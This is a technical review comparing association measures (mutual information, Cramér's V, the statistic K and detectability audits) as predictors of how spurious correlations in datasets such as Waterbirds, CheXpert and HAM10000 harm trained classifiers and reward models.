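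Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating mutual information*, measure the distance from each example to its k-th nearest neighbour when both variables are plotted together, then count how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. If the variables are closely related, examples that are close on one variable tend to be close on the other, so these counts are low and the estimate is high. The distances are shorter where examples are plentiful, so the resolution adapts to the data. Kraskov and colleagues describe the bias as minimal compared with binning.

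Their estimator is for two continuous variables. With a categorical label, one can instead find each example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then count the examples of any label within that distance. For a dataset with thousands of examples and one continuous attribute, 10 or 20 bins are probably good enough. Binning also produces a table that anyone can inspect, and Cramér's V requires it anyway.

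### Errors in the recorded attribute

More data would reduce every error described so far, apart from the information lost by binning. Errors in the annotations are different. Take the dataset with two equally common labels and two equally common backgrounds that match in 80% of the pictures, where V is 0.6. If an annotator records the wrong background for a random 10% of the pictures, the recorded match is

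0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

V is then 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and MI falls from 0.193 to 0.120 nats. In a balanced table, random errors at a rate e multiply V by 1 − 2e. If the error rate is known, for example from checking a few hundred pictures by hand, dividing by this factor recovers the original V of 0.6.

Recording errors distort the measures more when an attribute value is rare. In CXRMultisite, one of the two hospitals supplies only 11% of the X-rays. If 10% of the hospital entries were wrong, nearly half of the X-rays recorded as coming from that hospital would be from the other one, and V would fall from 0.32 to 0.21. The images would still contain the true differences between the hospitals, so the recorded table would understate the association available to the model.

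Errors that depend on the label can raise or lower V. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had no demographic records for most of their datasets, so they used a model to estimate each person's sex, age and race from the face. Suppose such a model tends to classify smiling people as women. In a dataset with equally many women and men among both the happy and the sad faces, it might record 10% of the happy men as women and 10% of the sad women as men. Women would then appear to make up 55% of the happy faces and 45% of the sad ones, which gives a V of 0.10 when the true value is zero. In a large dataset, this association would be significant under a permutation test, and correcting for sample size would not remove it.

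## Association scores compared with models' failures

Yang and colleagues published Cramér's V and worst-group accuracy for ten datasets, and the two are almost unrelated. If strong associations made models fail, datasets with a high V would tend to have a low worst-group accuracy.

The accuracies below come from ordinary training. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the photographs and X-rays, and BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For MIMICNotes they used a small three-layer network. ResNet-50 and BERT were standard choices in 2023 but are far smaller than today's leading models, so the accuracies may not apply to those models.

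| Dataset | Label / attribute | MI (nats) | NMI | V | Smallest group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird / background | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.2% | 69.1% |
| MetaShift | cat or dog / indoors or outdoors | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 8.6% | 82.1% |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia / hospital | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| CelebA | blond hair / sex | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.9% | 57.6% |
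| MultiNLI | relation between sentences / negation | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 66.4% |
| NICO++ | object / context | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0% | 35.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment / group mentioned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | healthy chest X-ray / race and sex | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| CheXpert | healthy chest X-ray / race and sex | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 41.7% |
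| MIMICNotes | death of a patient / sex | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.2% | 80.4% |

The *rank correlation* between two columns compares only the order of their values. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. If association causes failure, the rank correlation between association scores and worst-group accuracy should be clearly negative. It is +0.18 for V, +0.10 for NMI and −0.02 for MI.

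With only ten datasets, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only beyond about ±0.65, so there could still be a moderate negative relationship. But the figures would be surprising if V were a good guide to failure. CelebA's V is about a third of that of Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy is 11.5 percentage points lower. Yao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on both datasets and found the same order, with worst-group accuracies of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA.

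The smallest group's share of the training set is a much simpler measure than the association scores and predicts worst-group accuracy better, with a rank correlation of +0.94. This correlation was picked out from several candidates, which calls for slight caution, but chance would very rarely produce one this high in ten datasets. It is also consistent with the low weight that ordinary training gives to small groups.

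The smallest group's share of the data comes from the same contingency table as V. A strong association can make that share small, but so can a rare label or attribute value, or a table with many cells. In CheXpert, race and sex are almost unrelated to the label, yet the smallest group has only 506 of the 167,093 X-rays.

### The effect of rare labels

Models often do badly on rare labels whether or not an attribute is involved, so worst-group accuracy is an imperfect test of V. About 90% of the X-rays in CheXpert have the same label. When Yang and colleagues resampled the training data to make both labels equally common, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.3%. The resampling ignored race and sex, so most of the original failure probably had little to do with either.

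The same resampling, which balances the labels, raised accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%, but on Waterbirds only from 69.1% to 70.0%. Much of CelebA's failure therefore seems to come from the rarity of blond hair, which makes the comparison between the two datasets weaker evidence against V than it first appears. Giving the rarer label more weight in the loss instead leaves CelebA slightly behind Waterbirds, at 69.6% against 71.9%.

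In Waterbirds, the imbalance between the four groups matters more than the imbalance between the labels. Weighting the examples by label gave 71.9%, but weighting them by group gave 86.9%. One would expect this if the background caused most of the failure.

Rare labels don't fully explain the failures either. About nine in ten examples in MIMICNotes have the same label, as in CheXpert, but its worst-group accuracy is 80.4%. CXRMultisite's V is low partly because pneumonia is rare, so label imbalance can distort both the association score and the worst-group accuracy.

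NICO++ has the lowest accuracy of the ten, mostly for reasons unrelated to association. A model has to choose between 60 objects instead of two or three labels. Yang and colleagues also removed every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 images from the training set, so the test includes combinations the model has never seen. Finally, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of hundreds of group accuracies, some calculated from very few images. Several training methods score exactly 33.3% on NICO++ in all three runs, which is impossible with the intended 50 test images per group, so the worst group must have had fewer.

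A model can also fail when the attribute and the label have almost no association. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes. The label is whether the tissue contains a tumour, and the attribute is the hospital. Yao and colleagues report a V of 0.0004. Their ordinarily trained model was right for 84.9% of the images from one new hospital but only 70.3% from another, whose images look more unusual. The problem comes from the appearance of the new images, whereas V measures only how much the frequency of tumours differs between hospitals.

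### One dataset, different models

Models trained on the same dataset can fail at different rates, even though V is the same for all of them. Yang and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, another type of image network, on Waterbirds, starting from several pretrained versions. Worst-group accuracy was 26.5% for a version pretrained on 400 million images with captions, and 82.7% for one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags. This 56-point gap is wider than the one between the best and worst of the ten datasets in the table.

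The same thing happened with text. On CivilComments, BERT reached 65.6% on the worst group and GPT-2, another language model of that period, only 14.7%. Some of these models may have been worse at the task rather than more reliant on the attribute. Either way, nobody could have predicted the difference from the contingency table.

### Two values for CivilComments

CivilComments is a collection of internet comments. The attribute is the group a comment mentions, out of eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White. Yang and colleagues report a V of 0.19 for this dataset, while Yao and colleagues report 0.87, slightly higher than for Waterbirds.

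The two papers use the same formula and agree on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the formula does not explain the difference. But their data differ in size, as Yao and colleagues list 269,038 training comments and Yang and colleagues list 148,304. A comment can also mention several groups or none, so someone has to decide how to turn the mentions into a single attribute.

An invented example shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose that 600 comments mention no group and 30 of them are toxic, 200 mention Christians and 60 of them are toxic, and 200 mention Muslims and 20 of them are toxic. The same comments then give several values of V:

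| Coding of the attribute | V |
|---|---|
| No group, Christians or Muslims | 0.31 |
| Any group or none | 0.23 |
| Muslims or not | 0.02 |
| Christians or Muslims, leaving out the other 600 comments | 0.25 |

When the label has two values, merging attribute values can lower V but never raise it, so for a fixed set of comments, the most detailed coding gives the highest V. Yao and colleagues may have used a more detailed coding, but a V of 0.87 would still mean that knowing which groups a comment mentions removes 76% of the Gini impurity of the toxicity label. Mentions of Christians or women seem very unlikely to predict a comment's toxicity as well as the background predicts the bird in Waterbirds. The higher value may be an error, but the published descriptions are not enough to establish the cause.

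The choice between 0.19 and 0.87 for CivilComments makes little difference to the comparison across datasets. With 0.87, the rank correlation between V and worst-group accuracy would be +0.15. The choice matters more to someone who looks up a single dataset's score, and publishing the contingency table alongside V would have let readers decide between the two values.

### K, a measure based on trained models

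Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the difficulty caused by a spurious correlation depends on three things. One is how strongly attribute and label are associated, and the others are how easily the model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the label. MI covers only the strength of the association. To cover all three, they propose a statistic called K, which compares two trained models:

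K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ]

Both probabilities are for the worst group in the test set. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Train the same model again, but multiply each example's loss by the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / 56, or about 86, and each landbird on land a weight of 1.4. Relying on the background now costs the model much more.
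3. For the worst group, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels.

Suppose the worst group had three pictures, and the ordinary model gave their correct labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, while the reweighted model gave 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 3, 5 and 2, and the average of their natural logarithms is 1.13. Bell and colleagues write K as a ratio for the whole group, but their values lie between −0.47 and 2.39. A total over hundreds of pictures would usually be much larger, so the values are presumably averages per picture. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary one does. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference.

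Bell and colleagues call K a Bayes factor, but a Bayes factor normally averages over all possible settings of each model's parameters. K uses one trained version of each model, so it is closer to an ordinary likelihood ratio.

### Controlled tests of K

Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds to check that K responds to all three factors. Increasing the share of birds on matching backgrounds raised both MI and K. Adding random noise to the backgrounds lowered K, and replacing them with plain grey had much the same effect as complete noise. MI stayed the same because the noise changed the pictures but not the counts. Background noise did not lower K in a version where bird and background were unrelated.

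Adding noise to the birds instead raised K, because the background is more useful to a model when the bird is harder to recognise. MI again stayed the same. The bird's outline remained visible even at high noise levels, so this test did not completely remove the core features.

These tests are the clearest evidence in this section that the same association can do very different amounts of harm. They change one thing at a time, unlike the comparison between ten datasets. The number of examples in each group stays fixed, so neither rare labels nor small groups can explain the results.

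Bell and colleagues also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds has urban and rural backgrounds instead of water and land, and its K is 1.32, the same as Waterbirds'. Animals vs. Plants has photographs of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. Its K is only 0.22, although its V, MI and NMI are the same as Waterbirds'. A simple classifier could tell animals from plants but did no better than chance at guessing the continent, so a model had little opportunity to use the continent.

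This comparison is harder to interpret than the noise tests, because telling animals from plants may also be easier than telling waterbirds from landbirds, and an easier task would lower K too. The ordinary model's accuracy still varied across the four groups in Animals vs. Plants, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about half the 12.7 points for Waterbirds. Since the continent is so hard to detect, the imbalance between the labels may account for much of this remaining variation.

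### The limits of K

Rare labels are a problem for K, as they are for worst-group accuracy. CheXpert has a V of only 0.03, yet its K is 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues interpret K as task difficulty due to spurious correlation, but CheXpert has hardly any correlation between attribute and label. Its K is probably high because giving small groups more weight also gives more weight to the rare label. K therefore rises when reweighting fixes a label imbalance, even if the attribute plays no part. A baseline model reweighted by label, instead of the ordinary one, would probably separate the two effects better.

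The K of 2.39 for CelebA, the highest that Bell and colleagues report, may be inflated in the same way. MetaShift has a K of only 0.18 despite its V of 0.41, which fits its high worst-group accuracy. However, K partly measures how badly the ordinary model does on its worst group, so its agreement with models' failures is less impressive than it would be for a measure available before training.

Calculating K also requires the attribute of every training example to set the weights, and the attribute of the test examples to find the worst group. MI and V require the attribute too, but not the two trained models that K requires. K became less able to detect the correlation as Bell and colleagues randomly changed more of the recorded backgrounds.

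The result applies to one type of model. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they warn against comparing K between the two. The K of 1.00 for CivilComments therefore doesn't mean that its correlation is less harmful than the one in Waterbirds. Within one type of model, K seems fairly stable. When they changed the learning rate or the batch size, the new values had a correlation above 0.9 with the original ones. When they replaced the reweighted model with one trained to minimise the loss on the worst group, the correlation was 0.97.

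Bell and colleagues wanted K to help people choose a remedy for their own dataset by finding the benchmark with the closest K and using the method that works best on it. In six of eight tests, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than using the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The gains were between 0.2 and 2.2 points, so K was only modestly useful.

### How dataset bias passes to models of facial expressions

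V matches models' failures much better when researchers vary the association within one dataset and keep the rest as similar as possible. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, did this with AffectNet, a collection of faces labelled with seven expressions. They selected equal numbers of women and men for each expression, then raised the share of men or women in one expression at a time. Each training set had about 117,000 images. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and measured its *recall*, the share of faces with a given expression that it recognises.

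Recall for angry women was 44 points lower than for angry men when all the angry faces in training were men, and 47 points higher when they were all women. The counts for these datasets give a V of only about 0.24, because angry faces are 6% of the images. The original AffectNet has a V of 0.19, so a value in this range can come from a mild imbalance across several expressions or from the complete absence of women from one of them.

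V also ranked the expressions differently from the models' failures. Making all the happy faces one sex gives a V of 0.56, and doing the same to the neutral faces gives 0.47. But the difference in recall was larger for neutral faces (up to 76 points) than for happy ones (around 60). The smile may make happy faces easier to recognise, regardless of sex.

The researchers also removed one sex from the whole training set, which leaves no association for V to measure. On average, recall was only 6 or 7 points lower for the missing sex than for the other. The exception was anger, where a model trained without women had a recall 24 points lower for women. This supports the idea behind V, since an imbalance that differed between expressions did far more harm than an equally extreme one that affected them all. It also shows that a V of zero does not guarantee equal performance.

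*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to race and to datasets with two biased expressions. The researchers trained models on 198 datasets and compared V with seven measures of how differently each model treated the groups. The average rank correlation was above 0.53 for every measure and reached 0.70 for differences in how often the model predicted each expression. In a third of the datasets, the researchers changed only the overall mix of people, so V was zero by design.

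This relationship is much stronger than the one across Yang and colleagues' datasets, but the two results are compatible. The facial-expression experiments all used the same task, type of model and source of images, so differences in V mostly reflected differences in how biased the data were. Across unrelated datasets, the difficulty of the task and the visibility of the attribute also vary. V therefore seems more useful for comparing two versions of a dataset than for comparing a dataset of birds with one of X-rays.

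Even within this experiment, V put some cases in the wrong order. It was higher for a bias in the happy faces than for opposite biases in the angry and sad faces, such as angry women and sad men. At the extremes, V calculated from the counts is 0.56 for the first and about 0.39 for the second. But on most measures, the models picked up more bias from the datasets with two biased expressions, though a few showed the reverse at the extremes.

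Dominguez-Catena and colleagues conclude that existing dataset measures miss the extra effect of biasing several expressions at once. Differences in weighting may be a simpler explanation for part of the disagreement. V gives happy faces a large weight because they are nearly half of the images, whereas many of the model measures average over expressions with equal weight. Two biased expressions can then raise the average more than one does, even if the model learns each bias in the same way.

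The recorded sex and race were again another model's estimates, and the researchers studied only one collection of images and one type of network.

### Preference data and reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on pairs of responses in which people have chosen the better one, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If people tend to choose longer responses or ones with bullet points, the reward model may learn to score those features highly even when they don't make the response better.

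In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 training examples for four reward models based on the language models Gemma and Llama. When only one of the two responses used a list format, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If the attribute is the position of the response with the feature, the label is the position of the chosen response, and the order is random, V is 0.31 for lists, the same as for CelebA, and 0.09 for jargon.

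To measure reliance, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest of the content roughly the same. They then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. They compared the reward models' preferences with people's on 100 pairs for each feature.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs for lists, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon. Jargon therefore led to more disagreement, even though it had the weaker association in training. The models did rely on lists, but this caused little disagreement because the people in the test also preferred lists.

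Across the features studied, which also included length, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. These figures come from the rewritten pairs, not the training data, so they can't show that the models exaggerated a correlation they had been trained on. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that simple correlations are not enough to measure reliance, because features such as length and jargon often occur together.

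They also tested whether changing the association would help, by training the reward models further on pairs where the rejected response had the exaggerated feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. So the associations in training data do influence these models, but the improvement was modest, and the disagreement may also have other causes.

*FiLoRA* (2026) used MI to rank groups of features by association with the label. Several of the highest-ranked groups consisted mainly of features annotated as spurious rather than core. Ranking features by MI therefore gives a list of candidates to investigate, but some high-scoring features will be ones that a model should use.

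One way to narrow such a list is to look at the examples that go against the association. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each feature associated with a label, it takes the training examples that have the feature but a different label, and calculates how often the model wrongly predicts the associated label. It then tests whether this rate is higher than when the feature is absent. In Waterbirds, this would mean checking whether a model mistakes landbirds for waterbirds more often on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds.

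Only features that pass this test go on to a second one, which takes more work because the researchers generate altered texts to check for a causal effect. The first test needs no new data because it uses training examples, but a model that has memorised their labels will get most of the exceptions right, even if it relies on the feature for new texts. Running the test on examples kept out of training would avoid this problem, provided that they include enough exceptions.

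## Whether a model can detect the attribute in its input

A contingency table contains the recorded attribute, but a classifier normally receives only the input X, such as the pixels of a photograph. It can use the attribute only to the extent that X reveals it. Suppose that in a set of handwritten digits, 90% of those from 0 to 4 are coloured red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 are coloured green. The label is low or high, and both are equally common, so V between colour and label is 0.8. If a model receives the pictures in greyscale, with red and green digits equally bright, it can't learn to use the colour, although V is still 0.8. If the conversion instead makes red digits darker than green ones, as a common formula does for pure red and pure green, a model could still tell them apart.

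The general rule is a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. A trained model calculates its prediction Ŷ from X alone, so for a given X, the attribute provides no further information about the prediction. It follows that

I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;X)

To prove this, one splits the information that A shares with X and Ŷ together in two ways:

I(A;X) + I(A;Ŷ|X) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;X|Ŷ)

I(A;Ŷ|X) is a *conditional mutual information*, the average information that A and Ŷ share among examples with the same X. Here it is zero, and I(A;X|Ŷ) can't be negative, so I(A;Ŷ) is at most I(A;X). This limit also applies to larger networks, because no calculation on X can add information about A that X doesn't already contain.

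This version of the inequality is too weak to show that a model ignores the colour. A perfect greyscale classifier labels every digit correctly, and most low digits are red, so its predictions share as much information with the colour as the labels do. A more useful version holds the label fixed:

I(A;Ŷ|Y) ≤ I(A;X|Y)

If red and green digits with the same label look alike in greyscale, the right-hand side is zero. The model must then be equally accurate on red and green high digits, apart from chance differences, and likewise on red and green low digits. It may still be less accurate on high digits than on low ones.

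### Utility and detectability

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking a dataset with two scores for each attribute. *Utility* is the mutual information between attribute and label, adjusted for their entropies and for chance. *Detectability* is how well one can infer the attribute from the input.

Nobody can calculate I(A;X|Y) from a table of images, because almost every image is unique. Pavlak and colleagues instead train a network to predict the attribute and measure how much its prediction, Â, reveals about the true value once the label is known:

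I(A;Â|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the dataset into three parts. Train a network on two of them to predict the attribute, then apply it to the third. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
2. Calculate the conditional mutual information from all the predictions, with adjustments like those for utility.
3. Run a permutation test that swaps attribute values only between similar examples. This breaks any direct link between attribute and prediction but preserves the link that runs through the label.

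The researchers tested the audit on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They removed repeat images of the same lesion, which left 7,387 images. The label was whether the lesion was malignant. Most of the attributes were artifacts the researchers added, so they knew which images had each artifact and could produce the same image with and without it.

### The invisible artifact

For one of these artifacts, Pavlak and colleagues left the images unchanged and gave some of them a random tag. They made versions in which the tag was more or less strongly correlated with malignancy. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the tag well above chance, although the images contained no trace of it. The networks could do this by recognising signs of malignancy and guessing the tag from those.

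Suppose half of the lesions are malignant, and 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones have the tag. A network that recognises malignancy perfectly, and predicts "tagged" for every malignant lesion and "untagged" for every benign one, would be right for 80% of the images. Its predictions would share 0.193 nats with the tag, and its *AUC* would be 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen tagged image above a randomly chosen untagged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the conditional mutual information would be zero, because the prediction is constant among the malignant lesions and constant among the benign ones.

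In the real experiment, the 95% intervals for the conditional mutual information included zero at every strength of correlation. Without conditioning, an auditor could have concluded that the tag was visible. The error would be largest for attributes with high utility, which worry auditors most. If the tag were on 55% of the malignant lesions and 45% of the benign ones, recognising malignancy perfectly would predict the tag with an AUC of only 0.55.

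Conditioning could also hide artifacts that really are visible. To check this, Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to images and reduced its strength until people could no longer see it. The noise was unrelated to the label, so here an ordinary AUC was a fair test of visibility:

| Strength of noise (standard deviation) | AUC for detecting it | Detectability | Share of shuffled values below the real one |
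|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | −0.0004 | 9% |
| No noise | 0.52 | −0.00005 | 60% |

The conditional score and the AUC agreed on which noise was detectable. At a noise strength of 0.01, detectability was only 0.05, but the permutation test still detected the noise. A low detectability score, like a low NMI, can come from a signal that a model can use.

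### Attributes that coincide with the label

Conditioning on the label limits what the score can show when the association is very strong. The conditional mutual information can't exceed H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the label is known. For Waterbirds this limit is 0.572 − 0.373, or 0.199 nats. If every bird were on its matching background, the limit would be zero. The backgrounds would still be just as visible, but there would be no exceptions with which to distinguish a network that detects the background from one that detects the bird. Pavlak and colleagues found that detectability scores did fall as utility rose.

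GooseReason-0.7M, a dataset for training language models, has this problem. Each of its 700,000 multiple-choice questions was built by removing a passage from a real document and having a language model write wrong alternatives. The correct answer is always text from the document and the wrong ones are always machine-written, so V is 1. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) avoided the need to condition by using a detector that received only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, and so could not judge whether an answer was correct. Its AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 answers, barely above chance.

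For questions about computer code, the AUC was 0.416. Xin attributes this to how the wrong answers were made. In all ten examples Xin inspected, the wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">", so there was little for a detector to find. However, reversing the detector's predictions would raise the AUC to 0.584, the same as for mathematics. With over 100,000 code answers, the difference from 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, so some pattern may remain.

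Xin then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the questions. If the model had learned to recognise the original text, it could have answered every question correctly. It got 28.3% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the low detectability but is weak evidence about longer training, because Xin trained the model for only 60 steps and ran the experiment once.

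Xin puts more weight on a comparison with a second model, trained on answers that a language model had paraphrased or restyled to hide their origin. Both models answered questions in which one wrong answer was restored to its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second. But the restored answer was machine-written too, so a preference for text from real documents would not have led a model to choose it.

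### Utility predicts damage when the artifact is visible

A detectable attribute does no harm if it is unrelated to the label. In another experiment, Pavlak and colleagues compressed 1,000 of the skin images enough to leave clearly detectable traces. They then varied how strongly compression was correlated with malignancy and trained networks to recognise malignant lesions. They tested the networks on a worst case, in which all the benign images and none of the malignant ones were compressed.

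Performance fell quickly as utility rose, and the AUC eventually dropped below 0.5, meaning the networks ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. As in the facial-expression experiments, the association score was a good indicator of the drop in performance when little else varied.

They then tested 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association. For each, they compared a network's AUC in the worst case with its AUC on test images where the artifact was as common in each class as in training. The audit classified 32 of the combinations as visible. The other four all involved very light compression, and their average drop in AUC was −0.0003 ± 0.0006, so performance did not measurably decline.

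Across the combinations, higher utility went with a larger drop in AUC, so Pavlak and colleagues consider utility a useful initial measure of risk. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause a larger drop. At each of the five levels of utility above zero, the rank correlation between detectability and the drop in AUC, measured by *Kendall's tau*, was between 0.72 and 0.80. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a tau of 0.8 means that about nine in ten pairs are in the same order.

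An association score is therefore more informative once an auditor knows that the model can detect the attribute. Tests by Bell and colleagues support this, since adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds reduced the harm but left the counts unchanged. Neither experiment gives a threshold for utility or detectability that would apply to other data. The worst case is also more extreme than most real changes, since a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the association completely.

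### Rulers, cameras and clinics

Pavlak and colleagues also audited the attributes already in HAM10000, and all of them were detectable. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, the presence of a ruler, and marks that doctors had drawn on the skin with gentian violet. Image source had the highest utility and the highest detectability of the four.

ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how such an association can arise. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while another was a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs. A model could then learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer and do worse on a smartphone photograph taken at home.

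An attribute that ranks low can still be harmful. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. Skin markings are the kind of attribute that ranked last in the audit of HAM10000.

### G-AUDIT

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. They also applied it to ISIC 2019, a larger collection of 25,331 skin images. The label was again malignant or benign:

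| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

The year and the image size do not directly describe a lesion, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could detect the original height and width even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. Some trace of the original size must have survived, perhaps in the sharpness of the image or the proportions of what it shows.

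The table also shows why a detector's success rate is a poor substitute for an information measure. The F1 score combines how many cases of each value the detector finds with how many of its guesses are right. Sex has a higher F1 score (0.736) than image width (0.510), but its detectability is much lower. Random guessing about sex would score around 0.5 because there are only two values. Width has many possible values, and the F1 score counts rare ones as much as common ones.

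Age has two thirds of the utility of the year of collection but only about an eighth of its detectability. A ranking by mutual information alone would place the two fairly close together, but with detectability included, the year is clearly the greater risk as a shortcut. Skin type is moderately detectable but has no utility in this dataset, while Pavlak and colleagues ranked it second in HAM10000. The result depends on which images the dataset contains, even for the same attribute and a similar task.

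### What a utility of 0.05 can cost

A utility of 0.05 looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1. To make utility easier to interpret, Drenkow and colleagues estimated the most damage an attribute with a given utility could do. They inserted an artificial attribute that a model could detect with certainty, such as a watermark in a fixed place. At first the attribute matched the label in every image, and they reduced its utility by reversing it in a growing share of images. For each level of utility, they trained a network and compared its AUC on similar data with its AUC on data where the attribute always contradicted the label.

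At the level of utility that the year and image size had, AUC dropped by about 0.2, which would take a model from 0.9 to 0.7. Some attributes in a dataset of intensive-care records also produced drops of up to about 0.2.

The score is low partly because of how NMI is scaled. In a balanced two-by-two table, an NMI of 0.052 means that the attribute and label match in about 63% of the images.

The 0.2 is a worst-case estimate, not a forecast for the real attributes. It depends only on utility and assumes full detectability, so it would be too pessimistic for age. It also assumes that the association reverses completely in new data. In a clinic with a single camera, every patient would be photographed with the same camera, so the loss might be smaller. A watermark could also be easier for a network to learn than the subtle traces of a camera.

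### When not to hold the label fixed

For the skin images, Drenkow and colleagues assume that the disease affects the image. They therefore hold the label fixed by training one detector on the malignant lesions and another on the benign ones. They then pool the predictions and calculate ordinary mutual information.

Pooling can reintroduce information about the label. With the invisible tag on 80% of malignant and 20% of benign lesions, one detector could predict "tagged" for every malignant lesion and the other "untagged" for every benign one. The pooled predictions would then share 0.193 nats with the tag, even though it isn't visible in any image. Averaging the mutual information within each label would avoid this. The information added this way can't exceed the mutual information between attribute and label, so it can't explain the high detectability of the year, whose utility is only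 0.052.

In other datasets the input affects the label, and Drenkow and colleagues advise against conditioning on the label there. Their example is predicting death from disease and trauma. Suppose half of the patients have a serious disease, half have an injury, the two are unrelated, and everyone with at least one of them dies. Among the patients who died, everyone without an injury had the disease, compared with half of those with an injury. Holding the label fixed has created an association between injury and disease, so an audit could wrongly report that disease data reveal an injury.

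The auditor must therefore decide which way the influence runs before calculating detectability. Drenkow and colleagues consider the direction unclear for their text dataset, which contains 5,201 excerpts from medical records that doctors and a research assistant had checked for stigmatising language. They calculated detectability both ways and found only small differences.

### Detectability depends on the detector

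By the data-processing inequality, I(A;Â|Y) is at most I(A;X|Y). A clearly positive score therefore shows that the input contains information about the attribute, but a score of zero may only mean that the detector failed to find it. A model with a different design could still find it while learning the main task.

*ShortKit-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, examines *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent images. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings, called *probes*, detected the patients' sex but not their race. Several other methods repeatedly indicated that the embeddings contained information about race. An auditor who used only the probes could have wrongly concluded that they didn't.

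A linear probe fits a weighted sum of the numbers that is higher for one attribute value than for the other. It can miss an attribute that depends on how two numbers relate. For example, if each number is high or low and the attribute is present exactly when they match, no weighted sum separates the two cases, although a small network could easily learn the rule.

Pavlak and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to detect the artifacts and a stronger network, a Swin transformer, to recognise malignancy. The four combinations that the detector missed did not measurably harm the stronger network, which suggests that the detector was good enough for those artifacts. It may not be good enough for an attribute with subtler traces.

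Drenkow and colleagues compared six types of detector on 34,386 intensive-care records. They also tested whether the attributes the detectors found could be recovered from a network trained to predict death, by keeping its other layers fixed and training a new final layer to predict each attribute. The rank correlations between recoverability and detectability ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. The detectors that best predicted death were not always the best at finding attributes, so the researchers suggest using several models of different complexity.

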